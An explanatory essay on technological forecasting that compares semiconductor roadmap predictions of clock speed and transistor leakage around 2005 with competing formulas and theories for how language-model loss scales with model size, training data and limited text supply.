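In the 2001 table, the clock-frequency target rises 2.4-fold from the 130 nm generation in 2001 to the 90 nm generation in 2004, because designers still had some logic to remove from each cycle. It then rises about 1.7-fold per generation until 2013 and 1.5-fold in the last step. The roadmap's engineers thus predicted, three years before the break, that frequency would stop doubling each generation, but they expected growth to continue at well over half the previous rate.

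Kahng's slides also show a more pessimistic scenario from the 2000 update, which assumed that only shorter gates would make processors faster. Clock speed starts at 0.6 GHz in 1999 and doubles every four years until 2005, then every six. This gives 1.7 GHz for 2005, less than half of what the Pentium 4 reached, and 4.8 GHz for 2014. The fastest desktop chips of 2026 peak at about 6 GHz, so the scenario came much closer to the long-term outcome than the official targets did, although neither included a heat limit.

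The ITRS engineers raised their clock targets again in the 2003 edition, published the year before Intel cancelled its fastest chips. New circuit designs had persuaded them that a clock cycle could shrink from 16 FO4 to 12, which makes a clock a third faster on the same transistors. They expected to reach this in the 90 nm generation, after which clock speed would rise only as fast as transistor speed.

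### Threshold voltages near zero

To keep transistors getting 17 percent faster each year while the supply voltage fell, the device group had to lower the threshold voltage too. Leakage prevents a fast processor's threshold from going much below 0.2 volts, and the 2001 edition already started at that level. Kahng's table gives the following values for fast processor transistors and low-standby phone transistors. Off-current is the leakage current per micrometre of transistor width at room temperature when the transistor is off.

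| Year | Threshold, fast | Off-current, fast | Threshold, low-standby | Off-current, low-standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.19 V | 10 nA | 0.51 V | 0.001 nA |
| 2005 | 0.09 V | 300 nA | 0.54 V | 0.001 nA |
| 2007 | 0.05 V | 1,000 nA | 0.52 V | 0.001 nA |
| 2010 | 0.021 V | 3,000 nA | 0.49 V | 0.003 nA |
| 2013 | 0.003 V | 7,000 nA | 0.45 V | 0.007 nA |
| 2016 | 0.003 V | 10,000 nA | 0.45 V | 0.01 nA |

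The fast transistor's off-current rises a thousandfold in fifteen years. A transistor with a threshold of 0.003 volts is nearly at the point of turning on even with no voltage on its gate. The fast transistor's on-current is about 90,000 times its off-current in 2001, but only about 150 times in 2016.

With the 2005 values, a chip with 100 million fast transistors, each 1 µm wide and all switched off, would leak roughly 30 amps, or 27 watts from a 0.9-volt supply. That is at room temperature, and Kahng notes that leakage at working temperatures is 15 to 40 times higher. At 15 times, the chip would lose about 400 watts while idle, although the roadmap allowed a processor only 170 watts in total that year.

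The roadmap's engineers knew this. They proposed using the fast, leaky transistors only where the clock speed depended on them, and cutting the power to idle blocks. If one transistor in ten were fast, the same chip would lose about 40 watts, a high but possible figure. The share of fast transistors would have had to keep falling as off-current tripled between 2005 and 2007 and then rose another tenfold by 2016.

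The same engineers got the physics right for phones. In the low-standby columns, the threshold never falls below 0.45 volts, and the supply voltage falls only from 1.2 to 0.9 volts over fifteen years. The device chapter warns that such slow voltage scaling will make further shrinking difficult. Phone makers had fixed the amount of leakage they could accept, so the group calculated the speed possible within that limit. For processors, it set the speed first and let leakage rise as far as necessary. Both sets of columns use the same leakage physics, but only the phone columns, which treat leakage as a fixed limit, resemble what happened to processors after 2005.

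### How heat entered the roadmap

The editors also raised the power allowance for a high-performance chip with a heat sink, from 130 watts in 2001 to 170 watts in 2005 and 288 watts in 2016. The clock targets require even more power than this. Between 2001 and 2005 the target clock speed triples, the capacitance per unit area rises by a factor of 1.6, and the square of the supply voltage falls by a third. Switching power scales as CV²f, so a chip of constant size that used 130 watts in 2001 would use more than 430 watts in 2005, not counting any extra leakage.

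The roadmap's own engineers wrote in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* that processors built with existing design methods would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 25-fold by 2016. They explained that the device group had interpreted past clock-speed trends as requirements for future transistors, which had led it to large leakage currents and extremely thin oxides. Kahng compared the roadmap to a car in which every part thinks it is the engine, because each group set its own requirements without asking what the others could deliver.

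The engineers relied on processor designers to close the gap. The ITRS chapter on system drivers assumed that processors would have several cores from the 130 nm generation onward and that the number would double with each generation. It kept chip size constant, on the grounds that designers could not use more logic within the power limit. These assumptions were a good forecast of what the industry did after 2004, but a table in the same edition projected that clock speeds would pass 11 GHz by 2010.

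In the 2003 edition the projected excess shrank from more than 25-fold to nearly fourfold. Much of that drop seems to have come from assuming better cooling. The engineers had raised their estimate of how much heat a package could handle by about 2016, from 50 watts per square centimetre with forced air in 2001 to 200 in 2003.

The roadmap's engineers did not include heat in their clock-speed model until the 2007 edition. They observed that processors had settled at about 120 watts because of packaging and cooling costs, and they limited clock growth to a factor of 1.25 per generation, or about 8 percent a year. In the 2005 edition they had still projected that clock speeds would rise as fast as transistor speeds, at about 17 percent a year, through 2022. The correction came three years after Intel gave up on 4 GHz and was still too small, since clock speeds after 2004 rose by no more than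 about 2.5 percent a year. By the 2011 edition the engineers had cut the growth factor to 1.04, although they had also changed how they measured clock speed.

### An argument about forecasting

The end of the clock-speed trend later became an example in a debate about how to forecast. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) distinguishes two approaches. Someone taking an inside view predicts an outcome by working out in detail how a thing operates. Someone taking an outside view ignores those details and assumes the thing will behave like similar things in the past, which forecasters call its reference class. For example, a person planning a project could add up its steps (the inside view) or ask how long similar projects took (the outside view).

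Muehlhauser, who then led the AI research institute MIRI, thought the outside view works better for familiar tasks, such as writing a textbook, and the inside view works better when people understand the causes well and have few comparable cases. His example of a case that suits the inside view was the speed of a single processor. Someone taking the outside view would have expected the speed to probably keep rising, because it had risen for decades through several kinds of technology. Someone taking the inside view would have expected heat to stop the trend around 2005, because energy use per computation was falling more slowly than computations per second were rising. Muehlhauser wrote that the trend did stop for those reasons, in 2004, and cited the National Research Council's 2011 report.

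Forecasters disagree about what to do when neither an inside view nor an outside view is reliable. In passages that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends thinking through the causes anyway and drawing only loose conclusions, because people who rely on reference classes each seem to choose a different one. The economist Robin Hanson replies that inventing new mechanisms is far too easy, and prefers concepts that have already proved useful on nearby problems. Muehlhauser himself advises combining several outside views and then adjusting the result with an inside view.

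Clock speeds illustrate Yudkowsky's complaint, because a forecast made in 2001 depended on the choice of reference class. The previous thirty years of clock speeds suggested that the trend would continue, while exponential trends in industry generally suggested that it would end at some unknown time. A forecaster who looked at the limits physicists had announced for transistors would have found that most had proved wrong, and might reasonably have ignored the next one.

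### The hindsight objection

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post replied that this sounded like hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it had been predictable. The commenter argued that the break would count as a success for the inside view only if nearly all the experts who took that view had predicted it, and had not wrongly predicted the same thing before. A few correct predictions would not be enough if a few other experts had predicted the opposite. The commenter had lived through the change and remembered no such expectation among software developers, but allowed that chip designers might have known better.

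Other readers remembered it differently. One, also a software developer, wrote that it had been obvious in his circles that the speed of light would stop clock speeds from rising beyond a few gigahertz. Light travels 15 centimetres during one cycle of a 2 GHz clock, and signals in a chip are much slower. His number was roughly right, but his reason was wrong. The roadmap's engineers pointed out in the 2003 edition that signals crossing a whole chip no longer set the clock speed, because designers let them take several cycles.

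Another reader remembered loose talk in the trade press about 10 or 20 GHz, and a company roadmap that reached at least 5 GHz. He attributed the roadmap to IBM, although the 4 GHz cancellation he mentioned in the same sentence was Intel's. Intel had promised a 4 GHz Pentium 4, but the 10 and 20 GHz figures were forecasts and talk, not announced products.

### What Nickel found

Muehlhauser had asked a researcher named Nickel to look into the question, and Nickel posted his findings under the article. He concluded that engineers had known about the three kinds of leakage well before they became critical and that the dates they gave were quite accurate. He also found a sentence in a standard textbook, Jan Rabaey's *Digital Integrated Circuits*, which appears in both the 1995 and 2003 editions. Rabaey observed that power was becoming the dominant concern in CMOS design and that, this time, no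 new technology seemed to be around the corner to relieve it. (CMOS itself had been the replacement for the older, hotter circuits.)

Nickel's main finding was that the sources warned that scaling might hit a wall between 2003 and 2005, but he had seen nobody predict that it would. The roadmap's figures for clock speed and supply voltage were far too optimistic until 2005 and dropped sharply in 2007, but he wasn't sure they counted as failed predictions because the editors had described them as targets. He also noticed that the engineers didn't include maximum power among their reasons for slower clocks until 2007.

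This last point needs a small correction, because in 2003 the engineers had already cited the heat that affordable packaging can handle as a reason not to lengthen pipelines much further. Longer pipelines were one way of raising clock speeds, though, and the engineers did not apply the heat limit to clock speed itself until 2007.

Nickel wrote to several people in the industry to ask whether it had failed to foresee the problem behind the 2007 revisions or had simply kept ambitious targets until it had to admit defeat. Most replied with technical explanations. Robert Dennard briefly addressed the question itself, saying that he could not comment on wishful thinking versus hard facts and that predicting the future was difficult. "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game", he wrote, and he thought Texas Instruments had quit much too early.

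Nickel took this to mean that a sensible bet depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. A company that prepares for a chip generation that never arrives wastes some of its research budget, but one that stops preparing too soon may lose its business. So engineers who thought a limit was fairly likely could still have had good reason to publish targets beyond it. The roadmap is therefore a poor record of what its contributors believed, though this doesn't explain why the clock table left out heat entirely.

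MIRI paused the project before Nickel could finish it. He also could not buy the 1994, 1997 and 1999 editions of the roadmap. Robertson's article fills part of that gap, and the 1999 projections it reports for 2005 are more cautious than those in the edition Nickel studied.

### Applying the two tests

On the first test, the experts agreed only in part. By 2002 leakage researchers agreed on what would end easy voltage scaling. Davari and colleagues in 1995 and Taur in 2002 both said that lower thresholds would make chips leak too much, and both put the limit near 1 volt. Designers agreed that clock speeds could not keep growing as they had in the 1990s, as Agarwal and colleagues argued in 2000 and the roadmap's engineers argued in 2001. But no one in either group expected clock speeds to stop growing almost completely. The lowest growth rate that Agarwal and colleagues considered was 12 percent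 a year, and Gelsinger, who understood the heat problem well, still expected 20 to 30 GHz by 2010.

Specialists had therefore nearly agreed beforehand that supply voltages would stop falling because of leakage, but not that clock speeds would stop rising around 2005. Muehlhauser's example uses the second claim, so the commenter was right to object.

The second test is whether earlier warnings had proved false. Many had, including the minimum channel lengths predicted in 1972 and 1979. Most of these concerned oxides, impurities or wires, so strictly speaking they were different predictions from the leakage forecasts. Warnings about leakage had also been too pessimistic, though to a lesser degree, since by 1999 designers were already using lower threshold voltages than engineers had once thought practical. Someone who knew the physics could tell these warnings apart, but an outsider who only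 counted failed warnings would have had good reason to doubt the next one.

Nickel's finding is consistent with the forecasts of 2000 to 2002, with one exception. Gelsinger described what would happen if business continued as usual and then recommended changing it, and Taur expected trouble very soon unless someone made a breakthrough in managing power. But in their main claim, Agarwal and colleagues predicted unconditionally that clock-speed growth would fall from 50 percent a year to 12 to 17 percent. The roadmap's engineers were also unconditional when they wrote in 2003 that the historical doubling "will not continue". Nickel found no prediction that growth would nearly end, and the forecasts of those years don't contain one.

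The commenter's conditions are also stricter than Muehlhauser's argument requires. Reasoning from causes beats extrapolation if its forecasts had smaller errors, even if experts disagreed and none was exactly right. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a 2014 chip would run at between 5 and 10 GHz. Growth of 50 percent a year from their 1997 starting point of 0.69 GHz would have given about 680 GHz. The true figure was below 6.2 GHz, so the causal forecast was at worst roughly double the true figure, while the extrapolation was more than a hundred times too high.

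That comparison makes the inside view look somewhat better than it should, because almost any forecast would beat seventeen more years of 50 percent growth. Over four years the difference is smaller and the result less clear. The 1999 roadmap, whose clock targets grew by about 19 percent a year, missed the 2005 speed by 9 percent. The 2001 roadmap used a more detailed model of transistors and pipelines but missed it by 36 percent. Its engineers also reasoned from causes, but they left heat out of the calculation that set the clock speed.

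## The AI loss curve: its formula and the theories that explain it

The engineers who foresaw the leakage problem had a formula for it that contains a physical constant, the thermal voltage kT/q. People who want to forecast the loss of AI models also have a formula, which fits hundreds of training runs, and they have several rival theories of why it works.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a 10 percent probability would have a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gave it 100 percent would have a loss of zero.

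### The formula and its constants

The most widely used formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The other letters are constants that researchers find by fitting the formula to finished training runs. The term with N is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss that comes from the limited amount of text. Both shrink as N and D grow. E, the irreducible loss, would remain even if both were infinite. The usual interpretation is that E measures how unpredictable the text itself is, since even someone who knew a language perfectly could not be sure of the next word.

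Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, to learn how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They concluded that the two should grow in proportion. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter, and people often call the formula Chinchilla too.

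Their published constants contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, left out five outliers and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as Hoffmann's group confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run. The new fit is

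L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to two models, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | E | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.817 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs 10,000 times as much computation. The typical probability it assigns to the right token is about 14 percent, up from about 8 percent for the smaller model. At a loss of E it would be 16 percent. The larger model has about six times as many parameters as the largest model in Hoffmann's experiments and four times as much training text, so it is outside the range of the fit.

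### Four ways for the curve to stop

People who say that the loss curve has stopped, or will stop, can mean four different things.

They may mean that the gains have become small, which the formula predicts. Going from the smaller model in the table to the larger one lowers the loss by 0.57. Another 10,000-fold increase in computation would lower it by only 0.11. With these constants, halving the gap between the loss and E takes about 49 times as much computation, whatever the starting point.

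They may mean that the loss is close to E, so there is little left to gain. By this fit, the larger model's loss is 0.14 above E, and bringing it within 0.01 would take about 2.5 million times as much computation. The loss never reaches E at any finite size, so whether it is close enough depends on how much a developer will pay to reduce it further.

They may mean that developers have run out of something, such as text. If only 20 billion tokens existed, the data term could not fall below 0.356, and no model, however large, could get its loss below 2.17. The formula would still be correct, but developers could no longer increase one of its inputs.

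Or they may mean that the exponents α and β, which set how fast the loss falls, change beyond some scale. Only this would be a failure of the law, comparable to the point at which supply voltages stopped following Dennard's rules. The new exponents could also make the loss fall faster. Predicting such a change requires knowing why the exponents have the values they do.

### How uncertain E is

In the middle of the data, Hoffmann's unrounded constants and the re-estimated ones give almost the same answer. For the model with 1 billion parameters, both give a loss of 2.53. But E is 1.693 in Hoffmann's fit and 1.817 in the new one, and β is 0.285 in Hoffmann's and 0.366 in the new one. For a model with 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's constants give a loss of 1.74 and the new ones give 1.84. Under the new fit, no model could reach 1.74, because it is below E. Besiroglu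 and colleagues put the standard error of their E at 0.03, so the two values of E differ by about four standard errors.

The uncertainty in E spreads to the exponents, because fitting the curve means estimating them together. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted published results for Pythia, a series of models of different sizes trained on the same text. Leaving E out of the fit nearly halved the exponent for model size. Earlier fits that omitted E gave much gentler curves, which may explain some of the low exponents, between 1/20 and 1/10, that *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites from a 2020 study.

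It is also unclear what E measures. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the entropy of natural language (its average unpredictability) has no intrinsic definition, because there is no known generating process from which to calculate it. Their own fits put E at about 3.18 for educational web pages, far above 1.82, but they used different text, and their models had only two layers and processed only 50 tokens at a time. Having more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, so a fitted E depends partly on the model.

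None of this matters much for dividing a training budget between model size and data. The new fit gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods, while the faulty constants would have given about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the recommendation holds when the analysis changes. The formula is useful for planning how to spend the next training budget, but it predicts the eventual loss poorly.

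### Filling in a surface

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, explain the power law by asking which input is in short supply.

If a developer trains the same model on more and more text, its loss approaches the lowest possible for a model of that size. A limited sample differs by chance from the language as a whole, and these differences keep the loss above that minimum. Their variance falls as 1/D, so the remaining gap does too, which is a power law with an exponent of 1, whatever the text. A similar argument applies to widening a model that is already large for its data. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling.

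Resolution-limited scaling occurs when the growing input is scarce and the other is effectively unlimited. Each possible example, such as a picture, can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Real pictures fill only a small part of that space, a curved surface with d dimensions called the data manifold. A model trained on D examples predicts well near them and has to interpolate in between. The typical distance from a new point to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. For a smooth target function, the loss falls as a power of this distance, usually the fourth, which gives an exponent of about 4/d.

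By this rule, an exponent of 0.366 would need a surface of about 11 dimensions. Bahri and colleagues tested the rule on networks trained to imitate a randomly chosen network, where they could set the dimension d, and the exponents followed 4/d. The relation was less clear for image-recognition networks on standard datasets. Grouping the categories more coarsely left the exponents unchanged, while changing the pictures or adding noise to them affected the exponents strongly, as one would expect if the inputs set the exponent.

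If this theory is right, the exponent stays constant as long as the same input is scarce and the surface keeps the same dimension. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) analyses simple linear models and finds that there is always one bottleneck, whose exponent depends on the data, while the other inputs have an exponent of 1. A sudden steepening towards an exponent of 1 would therefore mean that the loss is approaching a floor set by the other input, and that adding more of the first will soon help little. Hoffmann's formula doesn't include this change, since its two terms keep the same exponents whichever dominates.

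The theory is hard to apply to language. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious smooth surface to fill in. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) argues more generally that it is unclear how such theories carry over to language models. Developers also increase the size of the model and the amount of training text together, which the well-understood 1/D case does not cover.

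### Counting correlations in text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, base their theory on the statistics of the text instead. They argue that a model trained on more text mainly learns to use tokens further back in the context, and that two properties of the text determine how much this lowers the loss.

One property is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the reader sees more of the preceding text. If H(n) is the remaining uncertainty after n tokens, they find that it approaches its final value roughly as n^(−γ). The other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, which they find is roughly as n^(−c). (They write β for c, which would clash with the β in the loss formula.)

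A model can learn to use a link only if the link stands out from the noise in its training text. In a sample of P tokens the noise is proportional to 1/√P. The furthest useful distance, n*, is therefore the one at which n^(−c) equals P^(−1/2), which gives

n* = P^(1/2c)

Beyond n* the model can't use the earlier text, so its loss is roughly the uncertainty that remains after n* tokens. The gap above the final value falls as n* to the power −γ, or

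P^(−γ/2c)

The exponent for data is then γ/2c, and nothing in it comes from fitting the loss against the amount of data.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by a language model, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories they found γ = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185. At these values, ten times as much text extends the useful distance 3.7-fold and cuts the gap by 35 percent. For WikiText they found γ = 0.265 and c = 0.94, which predict an exponent of 0.141. They then trained models from scratch on different amounts of each collection. The measured exponents overlapped with the predicted range for up to 10 of the 12 smallest data sizes in TinyStories and for all 8 in WikiText.

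They also tested the mechanism. The loss on tokens with exactly n tokens before them falls along a different curve for each n, but if the theory is right, rescaling each curve by the right powers of n should make them coincide. The curves did coincide, and for TinyStories the match got visibly worse with values of c or γ outside the measured range. A LLaMA-type model was an exception, with a better match at a lower c. Coinciding curves are stronger evidence than a matching slope, since many theories could produce a slope of about 0.15.

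The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of the tokens within its range. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for distances up to 12 tokens and found that the error at those distances fell faster than the total loss. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks.

They also say the prediction should break down when n* approaches the longest stretch of text the model can take in, because more data can't lengthen its view beyond that. Their measurements imply a second breaking point. In WikiText, the link between tokens weakens with distance in two stages, with a change at about 32 tokens. They used c from the short-distance stage because their models did not reach further. If the links weaken faster in the later stage, a model with enough data to reach it should have a lower exponent, unless γ changes too. Someone could find that point by counting tokens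 before training any model.

All of these tests were small. The useful distance in the largest experiments was a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and take in 100,000 or more at once. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism still dominates at that scale.

### Power laws from data without any

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data does not. They built random networks of points joined by links, and generated sequences by stepping repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour. One network had 8,192 points and about 53,000 links. Correlations between steps in these sequences weaken exponentially with distance, and no other statistic they examined followed a power law.

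Small networks resembling language models, trained to predict the next step, still produced a power law. The loss fell with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted to the same points had errors about 7 times larger for model size and 24 times larger for data. A program that counted how often each step occurred would have an exponent of 1 for data, for the same reason as in Bahri's variance-limited case.

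They then made the task gradually more like language. Sequences that matched real text only in how often one token follows another gave an exponent of 0.98 for model size. Text generated by a one-layer model gave 0.55, and text generated by a two-layer model gave about 0.50, the same as real text under the same settings. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 or a little below. So a larger model helped less as the text gained structure, at least up to the two-layer stage.

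Barkeshli and colleagues don't have a theory to replace the ones they criticise. They suggest that larger models may have more good solutions, so training finds one in fewer steps. If so, small models fall short partly because they are hard to train, and they concede that a perfect training method might remove the power law for model size. They also found that nearly all of their fits changed with the range of sizes they included, and the usual error bars leave out this variation.

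### Fixed exponents and variable coefficients

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents have nothing to do with the details of the text. They split the loss into parts due to training time τ (the sum of the step sizes during training), the width m of the model and its number of layers ℓ:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E

Each exponent has its own explanation. A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Once the model predicts many tokens with fairly high confidence, the softmax responds less to further changes in the scores, so the gradients that guide training shrink and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). A model also stores more concepts than it has dimensions of width, so the concepts interfere with each other, and this interference falls as 1/m. Successive layers make similar small corrections whose errors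 average out, which gives 1/ℓ.

A model of width m and depth ℓ has roughly N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For the best shape, width and depth grow together, so N grows as m³ and both size terms fall as N^(−1/3). In ordinary training the model sees each token once, so the amount of text, D, is roughly proportional to training time, and the data term falls as D^(−1/3). The predicted exponents are both 0.333. The re-estimated Chinchilla fit gives 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02.

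Liu and Gore also fitted the time term to Pythia models with the exponent left free, and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker because Pythia covers a narrow range of sizes, but fits to the Chinchilla runs and to another model family, Farseer, agree with them. Much of the argument rests on three earlier papers by Liu, Gore and their collaborators, and Liu and Gore present it as a hypothesis that needs verification.

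In this account, engineers can improve the coefficients, but the exponents would change only if developers replaced the softmax or trained models on something much less predictable. Better training methods, such as the recent optimiser Muon, seem to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent. The loss gap along the best path falls as the sixth root of computation, so halving the gap takes 64 times as much computation. Liu and Gore also conclude that training is limited by the number of steps rather than by unique text, so repeating text might be nearly as good as finding more, as long as the text is varied enough.

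### Where the theories conflict

| Theory | What sets the data exponent | Value | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahri and colleagues | Dimension d of the data | About 4/d | A different input becomes scarce |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Statistics of the text | 0.14 to 0.19 | The useful distance reaches the model's limit, or the text's statistics change there |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | Unknown | 0.4 to 0.75, measured | Unknown |
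| Liu and Gore | The softmax | 1/3 | A different output function, or less predictable data |

The theories disagree most about language. Ten times as much text should cut the gap by about 28 percent according to Cagnetta's WikiText figures, and by 54 percent according to Liu and Gore's. Liu and Gore suggest that both are right at different stages of training. Early on, the probabilities are spread out, the softmax has little effect and the exponent depends on the text. Later, the probabilities become concentrated and the exponent becomes 1/3. If so, the curve should steepen at some point, but they don't say how much data that would take.

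The difference may have other causes. Cagnetta and colleagues designed their experiments so that only the amount of text limited the model, whereas in Liu and Gore's data the amount of text and the number of training steps rise together. The treatment of E may also matter, because Cagnetta's rescaled curves don't subtract this floor from the loss, and Barkeshli's refits show that leaving it in can halve a measured exponent. Doubling 0.14 to 0.19 gives 0.28 to 0.38, a range that includes 1/3, but this is only a hint that some of the conflict comes from how the researchers fitted their curves.

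The random-network results do not quite refute Cagnetta's theory. In those sequences the next step depends only on the current point, so looking further back doesn't help, and all the improvement comes from better use of the nearest token. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this kind of learning is fast compared with the slow increase in how far back a model can usefully look, and the exponent of 0.75 is indeed much larger than 0.14 or 0.19. The experiment does refute the idea that a power-law loss is by itself evidence of power laws in the data.

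The same results are hard to explain with fixed exponents, because Barkeshli's data exponent ranged from 0.4 to 0.75 depending on the data. Liu and Gore can reply that the softmax explanation doesn't apply to a random step to one of about 13 neighbours, because such a step is never very predictable. That reply is weaker for real text, where Barkeshli's small models had data exponents of about 0.41 under one set of training rules and 0.51 under another.

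### Fitted curves, and one that bent

A forecaster can also fit a more flexible curve without a theory. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) offers a formula whose slope can change any number of times. It covers model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate together. Fitted constants set where each change occurs, how sharp it is and how low the loss can go. Caballero and colleagues report that the formula extrapolates considerably more accurately than Hoffmann's.

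A more flexible formula helps most when the curve has already begun to change. A gradual bend affects the points before it, so a good fit might reveal it early, but a sharp bend beyond the largest trained model does not affect the data. *Skaling* (2026) shows how uneven the benefit can be. Its new formula has about half the error of the Chinchilla formula within the range of one set of Farseer runs (0.41 against 0.77), but nearly as much error at the furthest extrapolation (2.32 against 2.46). On a second, L-shaped selection of runs, its error at the furthest extrapolation is far lower than the Chinchilla formula's (1.57 against 9.82).

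Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, found a power law whose exponent did change. They trained networks to use the arrangement of a metal's atoms to predict how it responds to light. For training data, they calculated this response from quantum mechanics for 201,361 metallic compounds, which took about 2.3 million hours of processor time. They trained the same networks on seven amounts of data, from 2,500 to 160,000 materials.

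The exponent was between 0.15 and 0.18 on small datasets and between 0.38 and 0.42 on large ones. The change came at about 27,000 to 52,000 materials, depending on the network. Quadrupling the data cuts the error by about 21 percent with an exponent of 0.17 and by about 43 percent with an exponent of 0.4. Extrapolating from the small datasets would therefore have underestimated the benefit of collecting more data.

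Großmann and colleagues think that a small dataset leaves many solutions possible and the network learns only broad trends, whereas a larger dataset determines the details. They reached this explanation after seeing the bend, and could not have used it to predict that the bend would come near 40,000 materials. The evidence is limited to seven points per curve, although they penalised complicated formulas when choosing between them and found similar bends in three versions of the network. When they also varied model size, networks with about a million parameters followed a simple power law, and the bend appeared in larger ones.

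The resemblance to Liu and Gore's suggested change from about 0.15 to 1/3 is probably a coincidence, because these networks predict physical quantities instead of token probabilities.

The study also shows that a fitted floor can mislead. Großmann and colleagues expected no irreducible loss, since their data came from calculations without random noise. Yet when they held the data at 20,000 materials and enlarged the model, the error stopped falling beyond about 5 million parameters, and the best-fitting formula included a floor. When they fitted data and model size together, the formula no longer needed one. The apparent limit came from having too little data for the network. This mistake is harder to rule out in language modeling, because real text does have some unpredictability of its own.

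### Is there a kT/q for the loss curve?

Physicists had measured the thermal voltage, kT/q, long before anyone made a chip, and engineers could calculate the minimum threshold voltage from it. A comparable quantity for AI would have to be found independently of the loss curve and let researchers calculate the scale at which the loss stops falling.

E, the floor of the curve, would be the natural choice, but researchers estimate it by extending the curve itself. The two Chinchilla fits differ on E by 0.12, almost as much as the whole gap that remains for a model with 100 billion parameters.

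Cagnetta's c is the best candidate so far, because anyone can measure it by counting in a body of text, without training a model. γ is less independent. There are too many possible passages to measure by counting how uncertain the next token is after each one, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but it still comes from the same kind of measurement as the curve it predicts. The uncertainty is also large, with c at 0.94 ± 0.16 for WikiText, and both c and γ vary between collections of text.

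Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/3 is more like the 60-millivolt rule, since it follows from the mathematics of the softmax and should be the same for every model that uses one. But it sets only the slope, and a power law with a constant slope has no end point. The same is true of 4/d and γ/2c as long as d, γ and c stay the same.

The closest thing to a predicted point is the length of text at which Cagnetta's statistics change, or at which the model's context window ends. From either length, a forecaster could infer that the exponent should change and roughly how much data that would take. Nobody has yet tested such a prediction on a large model.

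It was also easier to derive a limit from transistor leakage, because a tenfold error in the acceptable leakage moved the minimum threshold voltage by only about 0.1 volts. A limit derived from the loss curve depends far more on what people will accept. If developers are willing to use ten times as much computation as a forecaster assumed, they can train a model about three times larger on three times as much text and cut the remaining gap by a third.

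## How a shortage of data would bend the loss curve

Developers can train larger models for as long as they can pay for chips and power, but they cannot buy much more human writing. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that ten million people typing eight hours a day for a year would produce about 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The web grows on its own, but slowly. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has grown roughly linearly while the computation used for training has grown exponentially.

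### The floor under a fixed supply of text

Once the supply of text stops at D tokens, only the model-size term of the loss formula can still shrink, so the loss has a floor of

E + B/D^β

In a summary of their revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the data term is then 2085.43/(3 × 10¹⁴)^0.3658, or 0.0106, so the loss floor is 1.828. The floor is 1.833 at 100 trillion tokens, the low end of the estimated range for the stock, and 1.824 at 1,000 trillion, the high end.

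The table starts from a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 500 times Villalobos and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4. The table then compares a developer who has no more text, and spends any further computation on a larger model, with one who can still add text in proportion to the model's size.

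| Computation | Parameters, with text capped | Loss, text capped at 300 trillion tokens | Loss, text growing with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 15 trillion | 1.8404 | 1.8404 |
| 10× | 150 trillion | 1.8334 | 1.8326 |
| 100× | 1,500 trillion | 1.8303 | 1.8274 |
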